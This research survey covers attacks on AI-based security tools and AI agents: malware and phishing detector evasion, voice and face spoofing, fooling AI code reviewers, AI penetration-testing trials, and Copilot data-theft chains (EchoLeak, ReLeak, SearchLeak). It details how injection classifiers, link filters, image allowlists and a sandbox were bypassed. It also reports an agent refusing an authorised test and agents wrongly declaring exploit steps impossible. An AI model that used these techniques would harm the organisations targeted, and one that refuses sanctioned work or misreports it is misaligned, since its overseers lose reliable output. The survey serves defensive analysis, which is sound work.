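Additions can have side effects, though. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) describes these with a matrix *E*, in which each column lists every change that one modification makes to the features. For a linear detector with weights *w*, the entries of *wE* give the total effect of each modification on the score. In the paper's example, hiding the app's incriminating feature also inserts a new suspicious one, so the score doesn't change. Adding a feature that the detector associates with harmless software lowers the score by 0.5.

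Many published attacks fail because the altered app no longer works. Scano and colleagues ran original and modified Android apps on a real phone with a simulated user and compared their system calls. A well-known attack from 2020 produced modified versions of only 4 of 100 apps against one detector, and none of the four ran properly. With the newer AdvDroidZero, 28 of 50 tested apps kept their behaviour, compared with 46 for DroidBreaker, which makes much smaller changes.

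The table compares evasion rates when the attacker doesn't know the detector's weights.

| Attack on Android malware detectors | What the attacker sees | Queries allowed per app | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFadden and colleagues, substitute of the same type as the target | Verdict | 20 | 96.6% |
| McFadden and colleagues, all pairs of substitute and target | Verdict | 20 | 78.8% |
| The same, with changes picked at random | Verdict | 20 | 59.4% |
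| Scano and colleagues, apps from 2018 | Score | 10 | 96% |
| Scano and colleagues, apps from 2020 to 2022 | Score | 10 | 85% |

McFadden and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that decides which fragment of harmless code to add next and when to try the result on the target. The version that chose fragments at random is more worrying for defenders, because choosing them took no skill. However, they calculated evasion from each fragment's known effect on the features. The fragments also came from earlier work of the kind that Scano and colleagues found often breaks apps, so the 78.8% evasion rate is probably too high for malware that still runs.

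Commercial products are harder to judge. Scano and colleagues uploaded 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. On average, 27% of the engines flagged the originals and 13% flagged the modified versions. Signing the apps with a new certificate was enough to reduce the figure to 22%, so part of the drop was not due to adversarial changes. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of the ten leading antivirus products tested resisted the altered malware, while some lesser engines on VirusTotal missed much of it. An antivirus product can also watch what a program does after it starts, and adding harmless code that never runs does not hide that behavior.

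### Retraining on evasive malware

Adversarial training adds successful evasions to the detector's training data, with the correct label. In the notation above, the defender looks for

min over *w* of the average of [ max over δ in A(*x*) of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; *w*) ]

McFadden and colleagues alternated the two steps for 15 rounds, training a fresh attacker each time. They then tested the hardened detectors against attackers with full access to the model. Their own attack succeeded in 9.9% of cases and a different one in 16.3%, whereas almost every attack of this kind had worked on the original detectors. In the first month of use, the average F1 score, which is lowered by missed malware and false alarms, dropped from 80.4 to 74.8.

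The protection depended heavily on A(*x*). In another test, the defender trained with only half of the code fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3%. A defender can train only against the modifications it knows about, and attackers keep finding new ones.

Companies retrain detectors regularly because malware changes, but retraining can also undo the protection. When McFadden and colleagues updated a hardened detector each month with ordinary samples, attack success rose from below 1% to about 20% over three years. Adding newly generated evasions to each update kept it below 1%. The attackers in this comparison never updated their methods, so the low rates only show resistance to static attacks.

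A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, did little better than the other detectors, although combining several models is another common suggestion. McFadden and colleagues evaded it in 93.3% of cases with a matching substitute. Its trees all use the same features, so the same added code can mislead many of them at once.

### Phishing pages and emails

A phishing page has to look convincing to its victim, but the victim never sees most of what a detector measures. *CaFA* (2025) computed a set of feature changes that evaded a detector, including changes to the length of the web address and the number of digits in it. It then used them to guide changes to a real page that stole Office 365 passwords.

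*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) tested four types of model on 11,055 websites. On unaltered pages, each had an AUC of at least 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen phishing site had at least a 97.9% chance of scoring as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one. But against every model, more than 80% of the evasions that took the least effort relied on the same three surface features. A company would therefore gain very little by switching to a more sophisticated model that uses the same features.

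*Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) tries better features, based on how the parts of a page fit together. These are harder to change without spoiling the page's appearance. SpecularNet's accuracy fell measurably on one set of manipulated pages but held up overall. Those pages came from an existing collection, so they had not been designed to evade SpecularNet.

When a detector uses a language model, an attacker can evade it by adding a claim to the text being checked. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) added one sentence to phishing emails, describing the message as a training example. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model built to classify unsafe content, then missed 62% of the phishing it had caught before. The other models missed between 0% and 28%. One of them, Jev, was unaffected by this sentence, but when the attacker added a forged verdict from an earlier check, it missed 24%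 of the emails it had previously flagged. That rate is based on only 62 emails, so the true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 35%.

### Voice, face and typing checks

A voice login converts a recording into a list of numbers, *e*(*x*), and compares it with the list *e*₀ stored when the customer enrolled. It accepts the caller if the two point in nearly the same direction:

cos(*e*(*x*), *e*₀) ≥ τ

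The company sets the threshold τ. A voice-cloning program produces new speech that resembles the customer's, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to subtly alter a recording.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They set the verification model's threshold so strictly that only 0.01% of ordinary impostors would pass. The clones passed in 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of attempts, depending on the program. They describe this as a bypass of commercial systems, but they trained the verification model themselves, so a particular bank's system could do better or worse.

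Hong and colleagues also tested a detector of synthetic speech as a second check. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where it accepts fakes as often as it rejects real speech, was 0.83% on speech from the three cloning programs it was trained on and 24.84% on speech from eight other systems. At the latter rate, the company would turn away about a quarter of its genuine callers and admit about a quarter of the fakes. The second test used only 326 recordings, but the small sample can't explain such a large gap. They recommend requiring another factor besides the voice. This is a sounder remedy than the detector, because an attacker with a cloned voice would still need something else, such as the customer's phone.

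Attacks on face login often target the camera or the stored data as well as the recognition model. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business past and present attacks* (2025) reports that in 2017 researchers logged in to Windows with a paper printout. In 2021, others used a USB device that posed as a camera and sent fake infrared frames. Microsoft responded with a setting that lets administrators restrict external cameras. *Red Bleed* later showed that an attacker could convert the face in an ordinary video to near-infrared and use the result against a commercial Windows Hello module, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour. Insinuator also describes an attack in which the attacker enrols their own face on any computer and then plants the resulting template on the victim's machine. Only access control on the template store can prevent this attack, because the recognition model is working correctly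 when it matches the attacker's face to the attacker's template.

Remote identity checks, such as those for opening a bank account by video, often ask the person to make random gestures. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) ran 108 live sessions, some genuine and some with real-time face swaps fed in through a virtual camera. The time a person took to complete the gestures separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.732, where 0.5 is chance. This is too weak to use alone, and part of the difference was processing delay, which a faster computer would reduce.

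Some companies keep checking a user's identity after login by monitoring how they type or move the mouse. The system in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) recognised the right person from free typing 83.53% of the time when set to accept 5% of impostors. If it checked an employee ten times a day, it would wrongly demand a new login more than once a day on average. The test used recorded typing and did not include attackers imitating a victim. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports an experiment in which three imitation attacks on mouse-movement checks all worked to varying degrees. One of them used a neural network to generate movements in the victim's style. Longer recordings show a person's habits more clearly, but waiting for them gives an intruder more time in the account.

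### Misleading an AI code reviewer

Software teams increasingly use a language model to check pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted with a written description. The model also reads the comments in the code, which have no effect when the program runs. An attacker trying to add a vulnerability can include a comment claiming that the security team has already approved the code. Like the fraudulent invoice in AutoDojo, this comment is a false statement rather than an instruction.

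Studies appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether code comments can fool AI-based detectors. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026), misleading comments on 100 vulnerable code samples changed the detection rates of eight models by between −5% and +4%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), comments defeated four detectors more than 90% of the time.

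Adaptation explains much of the difference. Thornton wrote the comments in advance, while Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker read the detector's explanations and rewrote its comments to answer them. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on the review tools Claude Code and CodeRabbit, using pull requests that restored 33 previously fixed vulnerabilities. Fixed templates gave the attacker no lasting advantage and sometimes aroused suspicion. When a language model revised the description after each rejection, 32 of the 33 passed, including four that had passed with a neutral description. One description contained a bogus proof based on set theory, and the reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security. Each revision cost less than $2, and an attacker can make all of them on a private copy of the project.

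Newer models resist persuasion better. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers based on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with 159 real vulnerabilities and up to five rounds. Attacks that changed only descriptions or comments succeeded in 1.3% to 8.2% of cases. Attacks that revised the code itself succeeded in 20.8% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 15.7% against GPT-5.5. When the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer, the rate against Sonnet 5 rose to 44.0%. In one code revision attack, the reviewer objected that a file server allowed access to neighbouring folders. The attacker added the requested check and won approval, but the server still followed shortcuts to files outside its folder.

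The reviewer's explanations helped the attacker. When the attacker learned only the verdict, the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 fell from 20.8% to 11.9%. However, honest contributors need the explanations to fix their mistakes.

AI-based detectors sometimes miss malicious code simply because the file is large. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on 100 scripts that the company had already identified as malicious or abusive. Adding twenty reassuring comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, but the three most advanced models did no worse than before. File size had a much larger effect. Even without added comments, the models caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 17.6% of those over 3 megabytes. Cloudflare also reports that comments are most effective at preventing detection when they make up less than 1% of a file.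 That may be largely a side effect of size, because a few comments are most likely to fall below 1% in the large files that the models miss anyway.

### Checks that do not rely on the same text

Removing the misleading text can restore detection, but it can also remove useful information. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' experiment, removing descriptions, commit messages and comments restored detection in every case where that text had caused the miss. Thornton found that stripping comments made weaker models miss more vulnerabilities, since accurate comments help them understand the code. Wu and Nita-Rotaru got better results when they first analysed the code separately, without comments, than when they warned the model not to trust the comments.

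None of this helps when the attacker rewrites the code. Gong and colleagues therefore tested stricter reviewers against the 33 attacks that had beaten the default Sonnet 5 reviewer, again letting the attacker respond to feedback.

| Reviewer | Attacks stopped, out of 33 | Review cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions, Sonnet 5 | 0 | $12 |
| Default instructions, the stronger Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
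| Must run a static analyser, a program that checks code against fixed rules | 20 | $50 |
| Must re-examine the whole change every round | 22 | $53 |
| Must check that the underlying flaw is gone | 23 | $52 |
| Receives a working exploit and must run it | 29 | $73 |

Better instructions helped more than a better model and cost less. All six reviewers approved the genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, so the stricter checks caused no false rejections in this small test. The last reviewer is an ideal case, because a company rarely has an exploit for a flaw it doesn't know about. Every attack failed against at least one of the five stricter reviewers. This supports combining checks more strongly than the random forest does, because these reviewers look for different things.

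Thornton got the best results by giving the model a static analyser's findings, which raised detection to 96.9%. The benchmark favoured this defence because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysers could find every vulnerability in it. The result of 20 out of 33 in Gong and colleagues' test is a more realistic guide to what such a tool adds against an attacker who adapts.

It also matters how a company connects the code analyser to the model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues in which all eight models tested were swayed by cues such as a note that an automated analysis had marked the code safe. If the model receives the analyser's report as ordinary text, an attacker can forge a report in a code comment. A company can avoid this by running the analyser separately and letting its findings block a change even if the model approves it.

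## Trials of AI as a penetration tester and vulnerability scanner

An AI penetration tester searches for flaws, usually in running systems, and tries to exploit them to check whether they are real, whereas an AI code reviewer evaluates submitted changes.

### How an AI tester works

An ordinary vulnerability scanner is signature-based, which means it checks for flaws on an existing list. It misses any others, and it doesn't detect that a password left in a file on one server gives access to another. Later tools combined scan results into likely attack paths. T Y and Nath (2026) explain in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that these tools still relied on attack models experts had written in advance.

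In an AI tester, a language model picks each step and ordinary security tools carry it out:

1. The agent scans the network to list the machines and services that respond.
2. The model reads the results and proposes a weakness, for example that an administration page still accepts the manufacturer's default password.
3. It writes a command to test the idea, and the surrounding software runs the command.
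4. It checks the result for other explanations. A page that loads after a login attempt may be the administrator's console, or it may be the login form again.
5. It reports the flaw with its evidence, then uses anything it has gained, such as a new account, in the next round.

The company decides before a test which systems the AI agent may touch, and staff check the findings before acting on them. Some tools also stop for approval during the test. In PentestGPT, a person validates each command before it runs, while HackSynth runs without supervision.

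### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford-led trial on a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours of active testing. The professionals and the AI agents used the same kind of virtual machine, and the university gave each professional an account with a student's permissions.

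The researchers built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model hands tasks to sub-agents, and a separate triage step tries to reproduce each finding before submission. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other combined several supervising models with sub-agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. Both ran for 16 hours, but only findings from the first ten hours counted. The score rewarded severe flaws and technically difficult ones.

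| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall. Its ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it also came second on severity alone and third on both difficulty and the number of valid findings. But two of its 11 reports were false alarms, as were five of the 11 from the GPT-5 version. The professionals submitted two invalid reports out of 71.

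The trial's best-known cost figure, $18 an hour, is for the GPT-5 version. The version that came second in the trial cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional. It was still cheaper per valid finding, at about $105 compared with $290 for the professionals at their flat fee. However, the $105 leaves out the cost of the researcher who watched the agents the whole time, ready to stop them. A company that also wanted constant supervision would lose much of the saving.

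Some of the errors came from working without a graphical browser. ARTEMIS reported successful logins with default passwords because the server returned "OK", but it had been sent back to the login page. It also missed a way to take over Windows machines through a web console, which 80% of the professionals found. But it broke into an old server that all ten professionals missed. Their browsers would not load the server's outdated encrypted page, while a command-line tool could ignore the problem.

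The professionals found 49 different flaws in total, most of which appeared in only one or two people's reports. The best professional found 13. On a network this size, another tester with different habits is likely to find something new, and this is a better reason to use an AI tester than its rank against any one person.

The software around the model strongly affected the results. GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped in under 20 minutes and beat only two professionals. Claude Code refused the task, although the same model carried it out in ARTEMIS. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. This suggests that its main difficulty was working out where to look.

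The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the trial doesn't show whether the agents could have escaped detection. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks. The models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better, especially with graphical interfaces.

### Finding and repairing flaws in source code

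Nobody knew how many flaws the university network contained, so the trial couldn't count the flaws that everyone missed. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, could count them because the organisers had planted most of the flaws. In the final, in August 2025, seven automated systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on code from 24 open-source projects. The code contained 63 known vulnerabilities. Each team had up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

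The systems earned points for inputs that made a program crash or misbehave, and more points for a correct repair. Requiring such an input is a good way to limit false alarms, because anyone can run it and see the result. For most teams, more than 80% of these submissions were valid. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, also describe a harder task in which the systems had to judge 13 alerts from static analysers, five of them false. One system got ten right and another got nine, only slightly better than the eight they would have got by calling every alert genuine.

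Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of altered inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities without a language model. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the competing systems each found between 7 and 16 that the fuzzer missed. Language models helped most when a system could focus on a recent code change, or when an input had to follow a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form.

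Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to reliability. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the other systems. A company that bought such a scanner would have similar problems with its own unusual software, and a report with no findings might only mean that the scanner had stopped working.

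Automatic repair was less dependable than detection. About 84% of the winner's patches were correct, but for two other teams the share was less than a third. In a separate laboratory test, Claude Code wrote patches for the same vulnerabilities, and experts found that 20 of the 53 that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. A company can therefore let an AI system propose repairs, but a developer who knows the code should review them.

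The systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws in ten real projects and patched 12 of them. This is the competition's strongest evidence that such tools are useful outside a contest. The finalists had to publish their systems as open source, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, but most companies would need a cheaper version.

### From a known flaw to a working attack

A crash shows that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually has to do much more to take control of a machine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits this work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The benchmark used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with its normal protections on. The agent received a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. It had 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool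 call. Automatic checks confirmed each step, so an agent could not score just by claiming success.

In May 2026, the eight publicly available models could routinely make V8 crash, but only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, on one flaw and only when using OpenAI's command-line tool. Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test. The agents had the patches, which attackers can also study once they are published, so these results mainly concern companies that are slow to install updates.

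By November, the gap was much less clear. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) observed that agents usually stopped long before their budget ran out, and tried making them continue. They report results on 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, three more than in the main test. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open-weight model, completed 32.4% of the steps when allowed to stop as usual. With reminders to keep going and regular summaries of its work, it completed 53.3%. The share rose to 67.0% when the software also restarted the model after repeated attempts to stop and marked as unproven its claims that a step was impossible.

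This is higher than GPT-5.5's 58.6%, but MiMo had up to 2,000 turns and GPT-5.5 only 300, so the comparison is little evidence of which model is better. It does show that a test that ends when the agent gives up can seriously underestimate what an attacker could achieve by making the agent continue. The agents' own judgements were also unreliable. In 13.7% of the cases where MiMo declared a step impossible, it later achieved that step in the same run. A company therefore shouldn't delay an update because an AI scanner reports that a flaw can't be exploited.

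ExploitBench gives the agent the flaw's location, but the ARTEMIS trial suggested that finding where to look is a large part of the work. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) makes the same objection to many penetration-testing benchmarks, whose targets contain one relevant flaw or a single narrow path, and warns that they may overestimate how well agents would do in a real test.

### The Cathedral intrusion

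In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents got in through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's rules for outside security researchers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

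*Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), from the news-summary site AiSeek, lists pay details, meeting notes and Slack messages among the exposed data. According to the summary, Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company closed the access that day.

The case shows that AI agents can find a real route into the business systems of a company that takes security seriously. Unlike in the ARTEMIS trial, the defenders were not approving suspicious actions in advance. But this is one success, and estimating a success rate would require knowing how many companies Cathedral had tried, how much its staff had guided the agents and how many false leads they had followed. Cathedral benefits from publicity for its agents, and Anthropic benefits from describing the damage as small. The 12 hours are hard to interpret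 without knowing how long a skilled person would have needed. Since the agents reached neither the weights nor the source code, the case provides little evidence of how well Anthropic protects them.

### When the tested system attacks the tester

An AI penetration tester is vulnerable to prompt injection, like any agent that reads untrusted text, but it is an unusually good target because penetration testing involves running unfamiliar commands.

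Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, demonstrated prompt injection against CAI, an open-source security agent. They set up a web server with a page that supposedly revealed a vulnerability and contained an encoded command. The agent treated the command as evidence, decoded it and prepared to run it, which would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine. CAI had marked the page as data rather than instructions, but this did not stop the attack.

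Researchers tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each. Without defences, 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. With all defences on, none succeeded. The defences ran the agent in a container (an isolated environment on the tester's computer), filtered web pages, stopped the agent from writing suspicious scripts and checked its inputs and outputs.

The perfect score should be treated with some caution because the attacks were static and Mayoral-Vilches helped to develop CAI. One of the filters looks for wording from the test attacks, so an attacker who rewrote the page might get past it. The 91% success rate without defences is also a poor guide to current models. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist injection, and Dziemian and colleagues measured far lower success rates for general agents.

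A hostile system can also mislead the tester without giving it any instructions. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) planted false hints, fake results and decoy pages in web security puzzles. When the agents still solved a puzzle, they typically needed about 20 more turns. With the most effective decoys, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B solved between half and two-thirds fewer puzzles, while Google's Gemma-4 31B solved almost as many as before. These traps were fixed in advance, and nobody had warned the agents about them. In a real test, an intruder who already controlled a server could use decoys to keep the company's tester away from the flaw the intruder had used to get in.

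Defenders have used the same weakness against attackers. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built fake services that injected instructions into attacking agents, and report that this worked more than 95% of the time against models of that period. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a defence sent confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of the application. In tests with the attack framework ARTEX, every confirmed break-in was on the copy. A company's own AI tester could be fooled in the same way and report accurately on the copy instead of the real system.

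In *Rouxii* (2026), an AI tester recognised decoy systems in 19% of cases, but in 97% when its prompt explained the signs of a decoy. Such an explanation is useful to a company's tester, although attackers can also give it to their own agents.

### Isolation, credentials and the balance of risk

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning did not test the container separately, so their result doesn't show how much isolation contributed. If the attacker can't break out of it, a container can protect the rest of the tester's computer, but it doesn't protect the credentials and network access inside it. One of their attacks made the agent send its environment variables, including an access key, to the server. A company can reduce this risk by using a fresh machine for each test, with short-lived keys and no data from earlier work.

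A network rule that lets the tester contact only the systems it is supposed to test would stop a hijacked tester from reaching unrelated systems. In the CAI experiment, however, this rule alone would not have blocked the connection to the attacker's program, because the program was waiting on the same server as the malicious page.

Limiting a tester's credentials seems to reduce coverage only a little. All ten professionals in the ARTEMIS trial found at least one critical flaw, although they started with only a student's permissions. But a penetration tester's job is to gain more access. Once an AI agent has broken into an administrator's account, an attacker can use that account too through prompt injection. The company could require approval before the agent uses any access it has gained. Watching the agent and stopping it when something goes wrong is a weaker safeguard, since the attacks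 on CAI took only about 20 seconds and ARTEMIS sometimes ran eight sub-agents at once.

The benefits outweigh the risks most clearly when an AI system scans a company's own source code. It can do this in an isolated environment with no credentials for live systems, and it can prove many of its findings with an input that triggers the flaw. On a live network, an AI tester can find flaws that people and ordinary scanners miss, but it is worth using only if it starts with limited access and someone is available to approve the riskier steps. Giving it administrator credentials from the start would add a lot of risk for little extra coverage, especially if the company suspects that an intruder already controls one of the machines.

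## Case reports of data theft flaws in workplace assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot resembles the purchasing assistant. It answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, shared files and Teams chats, and only people inside the organisation can use it. In June 2025, the security startup Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak, through which an outsider could steal data from Copilot by emailing an employee. Fortune (2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

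Zero-click means the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The victim still has to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally for normal work, a condition that is very easily met in a company that pays for it.

### EchoLeak from the inbox to the attacker's server

The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft used to keep prompt injections away from the model. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains that Aim's researchers got past it by wording the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. An email that asks a colleague to compile some information looks like ordinary office email, so the classifier had little to detect.

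Next, Copilot's search program had to select the email. A short message resembles only a few of the questions an employee might ask, so the researchers wrote a long one with separate sections on several common topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence. They repeated the instructions in every section. Ravia reports that this worked for questions on various topics but gives no success rate. Reddy and Gujral classify this stage as a failure of least privilege, because Copilot put a stranger's email into the same context as internal files.

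The model then followed the instructions to find the most sensitive information in its context and attach it to a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is a new form of the confused deputy problem. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the employee. But the email also included a request that its "recipient" never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its sources.

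Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attacker needed another exit. Microsoft had put two controls in the way:

- **A filter on links.** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, Copilot's formatting notation, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. With this variant, the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.
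- **A list of permitted image sources.** An image makes the click unnecessary, because the browser loads it automatically. But the page's content security policy allowed images only from listed domains, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list.

Many of the listed domains belonged to Microsoft. The researchers searched them for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They found another in Teams that did not require this. The employee's browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and the Teams server then contacted the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

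Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's description from the public vulnerability record, a single sentence about "AI command injection" that discloses information over a network, so nearly all the technical detail comes from Aim. Reddy and Gujral's case study usefully analyzes the controls, but it relies on Aim's report for the facts and is not an independent test.

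### Earlier attacks that needed a click

Most of the techniques used in EchoLeak were already known. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024, in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon solved a similar problem in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

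In a note on Aim's report, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and another case of the "lethal trifecta". Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, said researchers had known the techniques for 12 to 24 months. EchoLeak's main advance was that it worked without a click, so a suspicious employee could no longer stop the attack by refusing to click.

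### ReLeak and the exits that remained

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same research team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, it published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak, which Simonovich (2026) presents as a sequel in *ReLeak: Three Zero-Click Data Exfiltration Chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. All three start with an unread email, and as Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) explains, a legitimate request to Copilot is enough to set them off. They differ in how the data leaves, which Faisal (2026) describes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*:

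- **Images.** Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image. When the browser loaded it, Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the address and so passed the data to the attacker's server.
- **Saved files.** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contained a link with the data in it. One of Microsoft's background processes later opened the file and followed the link.
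- **Code.** Copilot can run Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access. The researchers got around the restriction and sent the data directly to an outside server.

Microsoft's public entry for EchoLeak doesn't describe what the first repair changed. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the unusual form of link from incoming outside content, and that it reportedly gave companies ways to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. These changes made an attack harder to deliver but left the basic sequence possible. Eighteen months after the repair, a stranger's email could still enter the model's context, the model could still follow its instructions, and the browser could still load an image whose address contained company data. Bing had replaced Teams as the relay, and Bing's domain was already on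 the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

The file and code attacks sent data out by routes that EchoLeak had not needed, and a stricter rule about images would not have blocked either attack. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) highlights the sandbox because Microsoft had documented its block on outgoing traffic, and customers could reasonably have relied on it.

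Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code flaw, which it rated critical, on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November, at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Cato knows of no attacks that used any of the three. It says that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in this judgement, but the dates and the pattern of the attacks support it, at least for Copilot's resistance to injected text. According to Faisal, Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop any of the three.

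### SearchLeak and instructions hidden in a link

Another company, Varonis, found a related flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, which Taler (2026) describes in *SearchLeak*. The attacker sent the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft website. When the victim clicked it, Copilot used text in the link as a search request. The attack could expose emails, meeting details, internal files and one-time login codes. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) notes that filters for suspicious addresses may have had trouble catching the link because it led to a Microsoft domain.

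SearchLeak put the attacker's text in the user's request rather than in retrieved content. This matters for defences that treat the two differently, such as CaMeL, which would have planned its tool calls from the attacker's text. A simple precaution would be to show the employee any request that arrives in a link and wait for confirmation before running it.

Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it, but the output filter acted only on the finished answer, wrapping it in formatting that stops images from loading. By then, Varonis explains, the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, a permitted source, which relayed the data. Microsoft had mitigated SearchLeak by 4 June 2026, and less than three months later Cato reported another attack that went through Bing. The two attacks may have used different Bing services, so the second doesn't prove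 that the June fix was faulty.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official advisory for SearchLeak, states that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. It rates the flaw critical but gives it a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scores it 7.5. Microsoft's score assumes that the attack requires user action. Changing only that entry in the scoring formula to "none" raises the score to 7.5, which may fully explain the difference.

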